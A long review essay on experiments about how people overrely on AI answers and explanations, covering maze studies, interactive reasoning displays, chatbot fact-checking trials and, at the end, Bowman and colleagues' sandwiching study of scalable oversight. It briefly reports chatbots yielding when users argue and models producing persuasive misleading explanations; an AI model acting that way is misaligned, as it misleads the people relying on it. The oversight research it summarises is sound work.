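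Adding an explanation to the sources raised people's agreement with right answers by 6.5 percentage points and with wrong answers by 8.7. The explanation would therefore improve their accuracy if the system is right more than about 57% of the time. Any system worth using for fact-checking should be right more often than that, so a developer who looks only at accuracy will include the explanation, even though it also leads people to accept more wrong answers.

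Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one at every opportunity. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, and people who had sources but opened none were right 24.2% of the time. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, so this gap may overstate how much the sources helped. Although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, 63% of the people who opened one still agreed with the wrong answer.

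Participants were better at noticing contradictions than at many other things, but still not good at it. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of the consistent ones. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so any contradiction in this set meant the answer was wrong. The comparison rests on only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Sun warns that more powerful models may produce more persuasive misleading explanations, which would presumably contain fewer contradictions.

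Explanations and sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. Average confidence on a scale from 1 to 7 rose from 4.92 with the answer alone to 5.61 with both, while accuracy on those questions rose only from 21.8% to 23.1%.

The last two columns of the table are the most relevant to a comparison with interactive questioning. Most people who saw a bare answer wanted to ask something. Fewer than three in ten did when they saw an explanation, and the proportion was almost the same whether Theta was right or wrong. Explanations therefore made people less likely to want to ask even when Theta was wrong and a question could have exposed the error. Sources also made people less likely to want to ask, but those who saw sources without an explanation wanted to ask more often when the answer was wrong (47.1%) than when it was right (34.4%).

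These figures measure only participants' intentions. Participants could either write a question or state that they were satisfied, and some who were curious may have said they were satisfied because it was quicker. In the researchers' smaller study, where participants could question ChatGPT, they rarely asked for sources until they had seen the sample prompts. ChatGPT supplied sources in 17 of 48 tasks before that and in 30 afterwards. Across both halves of that study, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and they had checked a source in 7 of those cases.

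### When checking is worth the effort

Roughly two-thirds of the participants in Warren and colleagues' study opened every document, while participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment opened a source in only about a quarter of the tasks that offered any. One likely reason is that a box on the same screen takes less effort to open and read than an outside website. The five maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues support the general idea that effort matters.

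On this account, people who accept a wrong AI answer are often choosing to, though not always consciously. They can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it, and they weigh the effort of each against how much a right answer matters to them. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much less work than the alternatives. In many earlier experiments, the explanations did not do this. For example, reading a written justification for an answer about a passage takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

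The researchers used mazes so that they could vary the effort. Each maze had four exits, and participants had to find the one that could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and in most of the studies it was right on 80% of the mazes. In some conditions it also highlighted its proposed path, which passed through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

1. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not reduce overreliance. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it did.
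2. When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong suggestions more than with the highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation.
3. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to 0%, although only 15 people saw this version.
4. A bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze produced less overreliance than a bonus of 1 cent.
5. In a final study, which measured the money value people placed on the AI's help, they valued explanations more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

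A rough calculation shows why the size of the bonus matters. Someone who accepts every suggestion from an AI that is right 80% of the time collects 80% of the possible bonuses. Checking every answer perfectly would add only the remaining 20%, an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. If the AI were right 95% of the time, perfect checking would add only 2.5 cents per maze even at the higher rate. More accurate AI therefore gives people less reason to check each answer, and the remaining errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

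Mazes are a favourable case for explanations, because the path crossed a wall only when the AI was wrong, and the reader could see the wall. A written explanation of a historical fact offers no equally clear sign of error. A reader can quickly look for contradictions, but nine of the twelve explanations for wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues had none. To catch errors in explanations like these, the reader needs information from outside the text, and finding it may take as long as checking the claim from scratch. This would explain why written explanations save fact-checkers time without making them better at spotting errors.

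The same reasoning applies to follow-up questions. Asking one and reading the reply takes effort, and a reader who already has a satisfying paragraph has little reason to expect much in return. If she does ask, and the reply quotes a document she can open and gives the exact location, she can check the quotation in seconds. A mismatch there is about as obvious as an error in a factual claim can be.

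## Explanations the reader can operate without a conversation

A reader can also check an explanation with less effort if she can operate it herself. She might step through it one line at a time, or change one of the system's estimates and see whether the verdict changes. She cannot question the model, and it writes no new argument for her. Such displays fall between a static explanation and interactive questioning. A conversation both makes checking easier and gives the reader more text from the model, and experiments with these displays help to separate the effects of the two.

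### Stepping through a model's reasoning

The clearest gains come from an experiment on school mathematics. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed undergraduates worked solutions to word problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school questions. Language models had prepared each solution in advance in four formats:

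- **Plain text**, the usual *chain of thought*, in which the reasoning runs step by step in ordinary sentences to an answer.
- **iCoT** (interactive chain of thought), which displays the same steps one at a time, with buttons to move forward and back.
- **iPoT** (interactive program of thought), which turns each step into a line of simplified computer code.
- **iGraph**, a diagram that shows the quantities as points and the operations as lines between them.

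The three interactive formats also put the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the steps, and gave each variable its own colour.

The researchers recruited 129 students at two American universities and dropped four who had averaged less than 20 or more than 400 seconds per question. Each of the remaining 125 students saw only one format. They reviewed ten solutions, decided whether each was correct, and named the faulty step in any they judged incorrect.

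The researchers planted the errors using an existing collection of wrong solutions in which the faulty step was already labeled. There were nine types of error, such as miscalculations, missing steps, bad unit conversions and invented facts. Each student saw one solution with each type of error and one correct solution, all four to seven steps long.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step located | Seconds per solution |
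|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| iCoT | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| iPoT | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| iGraph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on accuracy and locating the wrong step, although iCoT's advantage in accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.047). The differences among the three could easily be due to chance, and so could the differences in time. Zhou and colleagues report the same test statistic, 13.12, for their overall tests of accuracy, error location and time. Three different outcomes would hardly ever produce identical values, so at least two are probably misprints. The comparisons between individual formats have their own test statistics.

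Nine in ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% in the accuracy column, more than any group averaged. A format that only made students more suspicious would therefore have looked like an improvement. The column for the wrong step is better evidence, because a student guessing at random among four to seven steps would find the error only 14% to 25% of the time.

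The accuracy figures give a range for overreliance in each format. Depending on how they judged the one correct solution, plain-text readers accepted between 18% and 29% of the wrong ones, and iGraph readers between 5% and 16%. The ranges do not overlap, so iGraph readers accepted fewer wrong solutions however they judged the correct one. Because each person saw only one correct solution, the experiment could hardly measure how often each format led people to reject good reasoning.

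A later study, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), did measure false alarms, though none of its formats were interactive. It showed 50 people solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5 in six layouts, with errors planted in some of the solutions. With a plain chain of thought, people located the wrong step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of correct solutions. With a layout that split the problem into smaller problems, they located errors nearly as often (90.5%) but raised false alarms on 20.8% of correct solutions. The layout that most people named as their favourite, which stated a plan before carrying it out, did worse than the plain chain of thought on both measures (57.1% and 19.2%).

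These percentages are uncertain because each person judged each layout only once. The false-alarm rates rest on a few dozen judgments at most, and a handful of people could account for the differences. All six layouts also dealt with the same problem, so anyone who had worked it out once could check the other layouts against that answer. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that adding structure to an explanation always makes it easier to check.

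It is also unclear which feature of the interactive formats helped. Among the students, 97% of iGraph users were neutral or positive about seeing one step at a time, against 57% of iPoT users. Yet iPoT users were about as accurate as the others, so control over the pace may matter less than having the numbers in view and in colour. A fixed page with the same panels and colours would have tested this, but the experiment did not include one.

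Some other studies of interactive reasoning displays mainly report how people experienced them. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), people rated structured steps in an interactive display as more useful and easier to use than a standard chain of thought. *ReTrace* (2025) compared two interactive views of a model's reasoning with the raw text. Its 18 participants understood the reasoning better with the interactive views and reported less effort. In the study by Lim and colleagues, participants also liked layouts that did not help them find errors.

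The students in the mathematics experiment were checking reasoning, not facts about the world. The word problem supplied every number and undergraduates know the arithmetic, so they could find each error without leaving the screen. The cost-benefit account of overreliance predicts that a better display helps most in this situation.

### Adjusting the system's estimates

An earlier experiment, *Believe it or not* (Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues, 2018), applied the idea to fact-checking. Its system searched for news articles about a claim, estimated each article's *stance* (whether the headline supported or denied the claim) and the reputation of its source, and combined these estimates to predict whether the claim was true. Readers could move sliders to change any stance or reputation, and the prediction updated immediately.

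The participants were crowdworkers, not professional fact-checkers, and they judged only five claims. The system was correct about 70% of the time on average, but its errors clustered. For example, many articles denied the false claim that the golfer Tiger Woods was serving a suspension after failing a drug test, but the system marked most of them as supporting it. Many articles in its training data had supported a different claim about Woods, so it had learned to treat the words "Tiger Woods" as a sign of support.

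In a first experiment, 113 people saw fixed screenshots, about half of which included the system's estimates. People who saw a larger number of wrong stance estimates made judgments further from the truth (p = 0.014). Correct estimates helped less, and their effect was less certain (p = 0.064).

In the second experiment, 51 people saw fixed estimates and 58 could change the estimates with sliders. Participants called each claim true or false, stated their confidence, and won or lost up to 20 points in proportion to it. The slider group averaged 1.72 points more per claim, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.166).

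The average combines results that differed with the system's accuracy. On the three claims where the system was less accurate, the slider group scored higher on average. On the two it got right, the typical score was about the same in both groups, but the weakest scorers did worse in the slider group. The sliders seem to have helped some people reject wrong predictions and led others to reject right ones, though five claims are too few to be sure.

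Points are also a poor measure of accuracy in this experiment because the scoring rewarded overconfidence. Someone who thinks she has a 60% chance of being right earns the most points, on average, by stating 100% confidence. A higher total therefore does not necessarily mean better calibration.

People in the slider group who left the sliders alone did as well as those who used them. The share of the group using the sliders fell from 79% on the Tiger Woods claim to about 45% on the last three claims. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that moving the sliders on the first claim taught people to doubt the system, which then helped them on the second even if they didn't use the sliders again.

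Sliders also let a reader get the verdict she prefers. If she distrusts the newspapers that deny a claim, she can lower their reputation, and the predicted chance that the claim is true will rise. The rise comes only from her own opinion, so it is not new evidence for the claim (its likelihood ratio is 1). If she takes it as confirmation, she counts her opinion twice. Nguyen and colleagues warn of this danger, which they call a self-constructed echo chamber.

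In a follow-up by an overlapping team, *The Effects of Interactive AI Design on User Behavior*, Shi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022) tracked the eyes of 40 people as they checked 12 claims about COVID-19 with sliders and 12 without. With sliders, people spent longer reading the underlying news articles and reported no more mental effort. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, by contrast, participants opened fewer documents when they had an explanation to read. Shi and colleagues recorded how people judged the claims but did not analyse those judgments, so the study doesn't show whether the extra reading made people more accurate.

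### When the error is not on the screen

Being able to operate an explanation seems to help less when the reader cannot recognise an error in what she sees. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always ...*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) had 18 people with machine-learning expertise make 1,400 decisions about whether an AI system had identified a bird correctly. The system supported each answer with similar photographs of the species it had named. The static version showed only these photographs. In the interactive version, participants could also choose which parts of the picture the system should use, then see its new answer and photographs.

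| Correct decisions | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 72.7% | 73.6% |
| System originally right | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| System originally wrong | 60.1% | 59.4% |

The researchers found only small differences and no significant gain. They suggest that the birds were already easy to see in most pictures, so choosing a region added little, and that the system was often too weak to correct its mistakes.

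The participants also seem to have taken it as a sign that an answer was right when the system stuck to it. They rejected the system's wrong answer only 52.6% of the time when it kept that answer after they chose a region, compared with 65.4% when it switched to the right species. Part of this gap may come from differences between the pictures. Even so, repeating a wrong answer after a new instruction resembles a chatbot's "yes" to "Are you sure?", and people may give both too much weight.

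Yao's (2026) master's thesis at Leiden University, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, offers minor evidence on a similar question for news. In the study, 70 people judged 25 short news items before and after seeing an AI verdict, which was wrong for 10 of the items. The explanation highlighted the words that had pushed the system towards "true" or "fake". For some items all the highlights appeared at once, and for others people clicked to reveal them three at a time, starting with the most influential.

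When all the highlights appeared at once, people switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one in 46 of 140 cases (32.9%), compared with 31 of 140 (22.1%) when the highlights appeared gradually. In the student's statistical analysis, this difference could have been due to chance. More people in the gradual condition had agreed with the wrong verdict from the start, which left fewer who could switch to it. Confidence rose by 10.3 points out of 100 with the gradual version and by 8.1 with all the highlights at once, though accuracy fell slightly in both. Highlighted words show what influenced the system, but they give the reader no way to check whether the news item is true, even when they appear gradually.

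### Easier inspection without new arguments

The mathematics experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of easier inspection. Students in all four groups worked from the same steps with the same errors, and nothing they clicked made a model write another argument. iGraph readers located the wrong step 19 points more often than plain-text readers. More information or a more persuasive defence cannot explain that difference, so the layout made the errors easier to find.

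A conversation lets the reader ask questions, but it also divides an explanation into short pieces that she takes at her own pace. Some of any advantage over a long paragraph might therefore come from the division alone. Researchers could find out how much the reader's questions add by comparing a chatbot with an interactive display of the same material.

The mathematics result probably carries over to the parts of fact-checking that involve reasoning from evidence in front of the reader. In the Tiger Woods case, someone who read the headlines could see that they contradicted the claim, although the system had labeled them as support. The result carries over less well to checking whether the evidence is real. Suppose an interactive diagram showed the argument that the drug left the market in 2011, with one box for the liver damage, one for the review and one for the regulator's notice. The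 verifier could check whether the date followed from the notice, but a box for an invented notice would look the same as a box for a real one. To tell which it was, she would have to find the notice herself or ask for it.

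## Chatbots against fixed corrections, and what remains after the chatbot is gone

A chatbot can give the verifier the notice on request or lead her through the check. Researchers have to assign people to the formats at random to learn whether either helps more than a written correction, and test the same people later without help to learn whether any benefit lasts. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) did both in the United States, India and Singapore in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, after preregistering their design and main analyses. *Metalearning* is their term for learning a checking procedure well enough to use it alone on new claims.

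### Real photographs with false captions

The trial paired real, unedited photographs with false captions. One photograph of an Amish parade for the president in Ohio in 2020 had a caption claiming that over 200,000 Amish voters had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. Examining such a photograph more closely does not reveal the error, so a person has to find out where the photograph came from.

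Each participant landed at random in one of four groups:

- **Control:** unrelated news and no correction.
- **Links only:** links to sources without any explanation.
- **Static explanation:** a written fact-check with reasons.
- **Chatbot:** a scripted conversation about each claim.

All three correction groups got the original caption of each false item and a link to the source article. Because they had the same central evidence, this is a fairer test of format than most.

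Jaidka and colleagues adapted the chatbot's script from Sniffer, a system that detects miscaptioned photographs. Llama-3.1-70B, a general-purpose model from Meta, wrote the messages. The script had five steps:

1. The chatbot asks what the person sees in the picture and whether it fits the claim.
2. It asks whether the evidence fits the claim.
3. It turns to the source, such as the article in which the photograph appeared.
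4. It asks the person to weigh the surrounding evidence, such as the place and the date.
5. It summarises the findings and gives a verdict of true, false or misleading.

The chatbot asks nearly all the questions, so this is not interactive questioning in which the verifier decides what to ask. In one conversation about the Amish parade, an American participant's answers mattered little, and the participant mostly watched the chatbot check the claim. When the chatbot asked why the picture matched the claim, the participant replied, "If I recall it help a lot." The chatbot thanked the participant and supplied an excerpt from the original article. It later pointed out that the photograph came from Ohio in 2020, not Pennsylvania in 2024, and called the claim misleading or inaccurate.

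Many people probably did not complete all five steps. The logs contain 12,912 messages in 3,823 conversations, an average of 3.4 per conversation, which is too few for everyone to have finished. In Singapore, the median time on the fact-checking step was about 55 seconds. Jaidka and colleagues report that at least 98% of the chatbot group in each country used the chatbot, but they counted anyone with at least one logged exchange.

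### Results straight after the correction

Participants rated how truthful and how fake each claim seemed, and the researchers combined the two ratings into a score from 1 to 5, where higher means more accurate. They call this score discernment, but it averages accuracy over all the items instead of measuring the gap between ratings of true and false claims. If most of the items were false, people could raise their scores by becoming more suspicious of everything. The paper describes the items in one place as six pieces of fake news and in another as a mixture of true and false claims, so it is unclear how much suspicion alone could have raised scores.

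| Mean discernment (1–5) | Control | Links | Static | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three countries | 3.206 | 3.219 | 3.234 | 3.268 |
| United States | 3.439 | 3.402 | 3.394 | 3.494 |
| India | 3.030 | 3.035 | 3.063 | 3.084 |
| Singapore | 3.191 | 3.256 | 3.277 | 3.260 |

Only the chatbot group did significantly better than the control group overall (p = 0.023), and the effect was very small. The gain of 0.062 points is equivalent to one person in sixteen improving by a full point and nobody else changing. The standardised effect is *d* = 0.097, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen chatbot user would score higher than a randomly chosen control participant about 53 times in 100.

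The statistical evidence is also modest. The researchers compared three formats, including the chatbot, with control, and a strict correction for three tests would require p below 0.017. An analysis of every individual rating gave a stronger result (p = 0.005). The gain was similar in all three countries but not statistically significant in any of them.

Jaidka and colleagues compared each format only with the control group, not with the other format. A significant result for one and not the other does not show that the chatbot and the static explanation differ. The chatbot group scored 0.034 points higher than the static group, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. In Singapore, the static group scored slightly higher.

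Jaidka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Jaidka and Shaz Furniturewala gave 894 people in the United States and India the same political information, either through a chatbot or as a static list. The chatbot users scored lower on discernment than the list readers.

All three corrections reduced people's willingness to share false claims by almost the same amount, so a bare list of links did as well as a conversation. Willingness averaged 2.70 out of 5 in the control group and between 2.54 and 2.56 in the correction groups, and all three differences were significant. Part of the fall may be general caution, because the researchers told the correction groups before the final ratings that they had seen "many true and false news" items. They also asked only about sharing false claims, so a person who became reluctant to share anything would be counted as a success. Willingness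 did not fall significantly in the United States, where the researchers collected data just before the 2024 presidential election and people were already fairly unwilling to share.

None of the formats changed people's confidence overall. In India, confidence was lower in the chatbot group than in the control group (3.98 against 4.09, p = 0.037). Jaidka and colleagues suggest that the counter-evidence made people appropriately less certain, but caution against reading much into a single result.

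The paper reports about 2,200 participants in the trial, but the researchers randomized about 4,280 people. The lower figure is roughly the size of the control group plus one other group. The counts for India also conflict, with 384 people assigned to the chatbot but 446 in the analysis of its effect on discernment.

### The same people a week later

About a week later, the researchers had 2,142 of the participants rate claims without help. They compared each group's change in discernment with the control group's change, so that an easier or harder set of claims in the second session would not look like learning or forgetting.

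| Discernment relative to control | Links | Static | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the correction | +0.013 | +0.028 | +0.062 |
| Change over the week | +0.017 (p = 0.77) | −0.014 (p = 0.81) | −0.100 (p = 0.090) |
| Sum of the two | +0.030 | +0.014 | −0.038 |

No group kept a measurable advantage. Most of the chatbot group's fall of 0.100 is the loss of its original gain rather than a loss of skill. If the chatbot's effect had worn off completely, the change would have been −0.062. The remaining 0.038 is smaller than the standard error of the estimate (0.059), so the pooled data do not show that the chatbot left people worse off than no correction would have. The last row is approximate because not everyone came back.

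The evidence of harm comes mainly from India. The chatbot group there fell by 0.163 relative to control (p = 0.075). When the researchers used only the last false claim from the first session as the baseline, the fall was 0.528 (p = 0.0008). It was about as large on claims the chatbot had never discussed as on claims it had, so people were not merely forgetting particular corrections. Jaidka and colleagues think a single conversation may have made Indian participants slightly worse at judging new claims.

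There are several reasons to hesitate before concluding that the chatbot did harm. The Indian links and static groups also fell when measured from the last claim, by 0.239 and 0.258, although either fall could be due to chance. In Singapore, the chatbot group did worse only on claims it had seen before and slightly better on new ones. One would expect the opposite if the conversation had damaged a general skill. In the United States, the chatbot group was well ahead of control in one test (+0.417, p = 0.064). The researchers also split the data by country, by starting point and by whether a claim was new, and that many comparisons would produce a few striking results even if there were no real effects.

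Jaidka and colleagues defend the Indian result by citing the test's 92% statistical power, meaning a 92% chance of detecting an effect of that size. But they calculated the power from the effect they had observed, so it adds no information beyond the p-value. They also found no evidence that the effects differed between countries (p = 0.77). That test had limited power, but its result is consistent with a small effect, similar across countries, that looked large in India by chance.

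### Whether richer formats fade faster

Jaidka and colleagues rank the three formats by how much explanation and live exchange they offer. Links offer little explanation and no exchange, the static text offers more explanation, and the chatbot offers both. The change over the week falls in the same order, from +0.017 for links to −0.014 for the static text and −0.100 for the chatbot. They argue that conversation engages people quickly but shallowly. In their view, people treat a responsive, confident and apparently thorough partner as reliable, so they trust its verdict without having practised the check.

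The conversation logs offer some support for the idea that people put misplaced trust in the chatbot's verdict. When the chatbot asked at the end whether they wanted to continue, only 76 of 6,280 conversations contain a substantive reply, and most of those replies simply accepted the verdict. But people taking an online survey have little reason to keep chatting, whatever they have learned. Misplaced trust should also make people surer of their answers, and the chatbot group was no more confident than the others, which is evidence against this idea.

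The order of the three figures is weak evidence by itself, because two are practically zero and the third is not significantly different from zero. The formats that helped more at first had more room to decline, and the declines follow exactly the same order as the initial gains. Ordinary fading would produce this pattern even if conversation had no special weakness. The design also cannot separate the effect of the live exchange from that of the amount of explanation, because no group had a live exchange with little explanation.

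The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on the gradient being real. Jaidka and colleagues recommend showing users the original caption and the result of a reverse image search, so that they can do the check themselves. They also suggest that a chatbot demonstrate the procedure once, then leave out more steps with each of several later claims, spaced over time. The trial tested neither idea, and everyone in the chatbot group got the full script each time.

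### A month of conversations

A longer study gave people more practice. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, recruited 105 people in the United States and Britain, of whom 67 completed three sessions over four weeks and passed the attention checks. The material was news headlines with pictures, some real and some AI-generated. Each session had three parts:

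1. People judged four items alone, two real and two fake.
2. They discussed the same items with a chatbot for up to nine rounds each, then judged them again.
3. They judged new items without the chatbot.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search and was instructed to persuade people of the correct answer. With its help, people's accuracy on the items they discussed rose by about 21 percentage points on average. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations.

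Without the chatbot, however, accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the drop was on fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items hardly changed. People seem to have become more willing to believe fake news, rather than worse at judging news in general.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the decline as relative to "before the study started", but Rani and colleagues compared scores from just after the week 4 conversations with scores from just after the week 0 conversations. Accuracy at the start of each session, days after the last conversation, is a better measure of lasting skill. It was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.127), and it was slightly higher in week 2 than in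 week 0. The researchers suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue caused at least part of the larger decline measured after the conversations, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. Boredom with a repetitive task could have caused some of the decline. The researchers also seem to have divided their 49 items among the three sessions, and their statistical model adjusts for differences between people but not between items. Harder fakes in the last session would therefore look like lost skill. The study also cannot show that dialogue is worse than text, because no group read fixed corrections. People who read them for a month might have declined just as much.

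The chatbot was also unusually trustworthy because, before the study, the researchers removed the six items it had misjudged. A person who always accepted its answer would have been right every time. Its instructions stated that the user could not look anything up or read its sources. These conditions reward trust and give people no practice in checking evidence, which they would need to do once the chatbot was gone.

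It is hard to tell what happened from people's own accounts. Rani and colleagues classed 27% of participants as "progressive learners", who came to feel that the AI was teaching them, and 21% as people who grew dependent on it. But the paper uses the same remarks from one participant, about being passive, to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

Participants could ask their own questions, but one conversation shows why that is not enough. The item was a fake picture of the World Economic Forum, an annual meeting of business and political leaders, with a hostile caption. The participant correctly rated it fake with 60% confidence, then asked who led the organisation, what he was worth and whether he had a political motive. The answers had no bearing on whether the picture was genuine, but the participant's confidence that it was fake rose to 75%.

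### When the system asks the questions

Rani and colleagues also had a language model label the conversations for 21 conversational tactics, then correlated each tactic with accuracy on fake items. Guided questions are prompts such as "What details can you verify?", and deep probing means follow-up questions that build on what the person has said.

| Tactic | Accuracy during the chat | Accuracy alone afterwards |
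|---|---|---|
| Guided questions | −0.18 | +0.29 (p = 0.047) |
| Deep probing | −0.12 | +0.19 |
| Asking how confident the person is | −0.11 | −0.42 (p = 0.003) |
| Playing devil's advocate | −0.56 (p < 0.001) | −0.24 |

(The figures are correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to +1.)

Guided questions and deep probing were associated with lower accuracy during the chat but higher accuracy afterwards. Valdemar Danry, one of the researchers, told MIT News that systems that "tell" people the answer are more likely to foster reliance, while systems that "ask" help them learn but are slower and take more effort.

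This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the correlations barely support it. The percentages in the paper imply 48 cases, and guided questions occurred in 40 of them, so the result compares 40 cases with 8. The correlation for deep probing could easily be due to chance. With this many tactics, some are also likely to reach p = 0.047 by luck. Most importantly, guided questions correlated even more strongly (+0.46) with accuracy *before* the chat. Rani and colleagues take that as a sign of learning over the four weeks. It could equally mean that the chatbot, which adapted its replies to what people said, asked more guiding questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes.

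An experiment that assigned the tactic gave a less encouraging result. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge 40 claims from FoolMeTwice, which Si and colleagues also used. After a first guess, people could request a hint in one of eight styles. One style stated the key evidence from Wikipedia directly, another built it into step-by-step reasoning, and a third was a Socratic question. For the false claim that Phil Knight created the sportswear company ASICS, the question was how Nike and ASICS are connected.

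Direct evidence and step-by-step reasoning both improved accuracy significantly, with step-by-step reasoning raising it by about 22 points. Socratic questions did not improve accuracy (p = 0.57), although people became more confident and spent 18 seconds longer on each claim than with direct evidence. Even hints that the researchers had deliberately filled with absurdities raised accuracy by about 18 points, probably because they still contained the useful facts.

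The ASICS question suggests why the Socratic hints failed. It helps only readers who know that Knight co-founded Nike, a rival company, and nobody could reply to it or ask for more. Each style was also tested on its own five claims, so judgments of the Socratic claims may have been harder to improve. Sabouri and colleagues call the study exploratory, and it measured only immediate judgments, not what people could do later.

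Socratic questioning may help people more with reasoning than with facts. Rani and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Danry and others in which people judged the logic of statements more accurately when the AI phrased its explanations as questions rather than statements. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor built to teach this kind of skill. The tutor asks for missing evidence, then challenges hidden assumptions, and rebuts an argument only when it is complete.

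The tutor also holds its position better than ordinary chatbots, which often give way when a student argues. In simulated conversations, a plain GPT-4o tutor kept its position 8.7% of the time, and the new tutor did so 87.9% of the time. Twenty people who debated with both rated the new one more helpful (4.15 against 3.35 out of 5). But nobody tested whether these people could spot a fallacy on their own afterwards, and people's sense of having learned is not a reliable measure of that.

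People can also learn from fixed text. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 628 people made decisions with AI advice. Ordinary explanations justified the AI's choice, while contrastive ones explained how it differed from the choice a person was predicted to make. These contrastive explanations differ from the pairs of opposing arguments in the ChatGPT experiment. People who read them became better at making the decisions on their own than people who read ordinary explanations, and they were no less accurate while they had the AI's help.

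The task was not fact-checking, so the gain may not carry over. Still, it suggests that text can do better than the static explanation in the three-country trial, which, like an ordinary fact-check, did not start from the reader's likely mistake. For the false Amish caption, a better text might explain that the real photograph of Trump supporters makes the claim feel proven but contains no information about voter registration. Researchers have yet to test a text like that against a chatbot and then retest both groups without help on new claims.

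## Talking to a model about questions one cannot answer alone

The chatbots in those trials either had the original source or had already judged every item correctly. People who question a model about an unfamiliar subject usually can't count on either. AI safety researchers study this problem as part of *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems that may know more than their supervisors. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried the simplest method, letting people talk to the model however they like.

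### Free conversation with an unreliable assistant

The experiment, run at Anthropic, followed a design called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The researcher picks a task that the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researcher uses experts, or an answer key, only to score the result.

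Bowman and colleagues used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. One was MMLU, the exam Lee later used to measure how models respond to objections. The other was QuALITY, which asks about texts of around 5,000 words, many of them short stories that normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model, which had the whole text.

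Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then 100 different ones without it. The model was an Anthropic chat assistant, weak by later standards. Participants could question it however they liked and could reset the conversation, which removed the earlier exchange from the model's input. They chose an answer, stated their confidence, and then saw the correct answer.

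| Questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model beat its best score alone by about 10 points on both tasks, and beat unaided people by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. These averages come from only four people per task. The researchers dropped one person from each group for doing too well alone (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY), because sandwiching needs participants who know less than the model. They acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where the model does not help. No group read a fixed explanation, so the experiment did not test whether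 conversation helps more than a written explanation.

Confidence rose along with accuracy. On MMLU, average confidence went from 54% to 80%, and people changed from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. Calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 points on MMLU but fell from 17 to 7 on QuALITY. Four-person votes with the maximum confidence of 99% were right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

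On the QuALITY task, the story was on the screen, and participants often asked the model for a quotation and then searched the text for it. In one conversation about a space patrolman, a participant asked whether he ever gets mugged. The model answered yes but then described him capturing a space pirate, a mismatch that is easy to notice. On the MMLU task, participants had nothing to look up, so they could only compare the model's replies with one another and with what they already knew.

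Bowman and colleagues suggest that the participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. Several asked for specific facts and definitions before asking the whole question, so that a wrong answer would not influence them early. Others turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between. One participant thought that these narrow questions made it harder for the model to invent plausible context for its answer.

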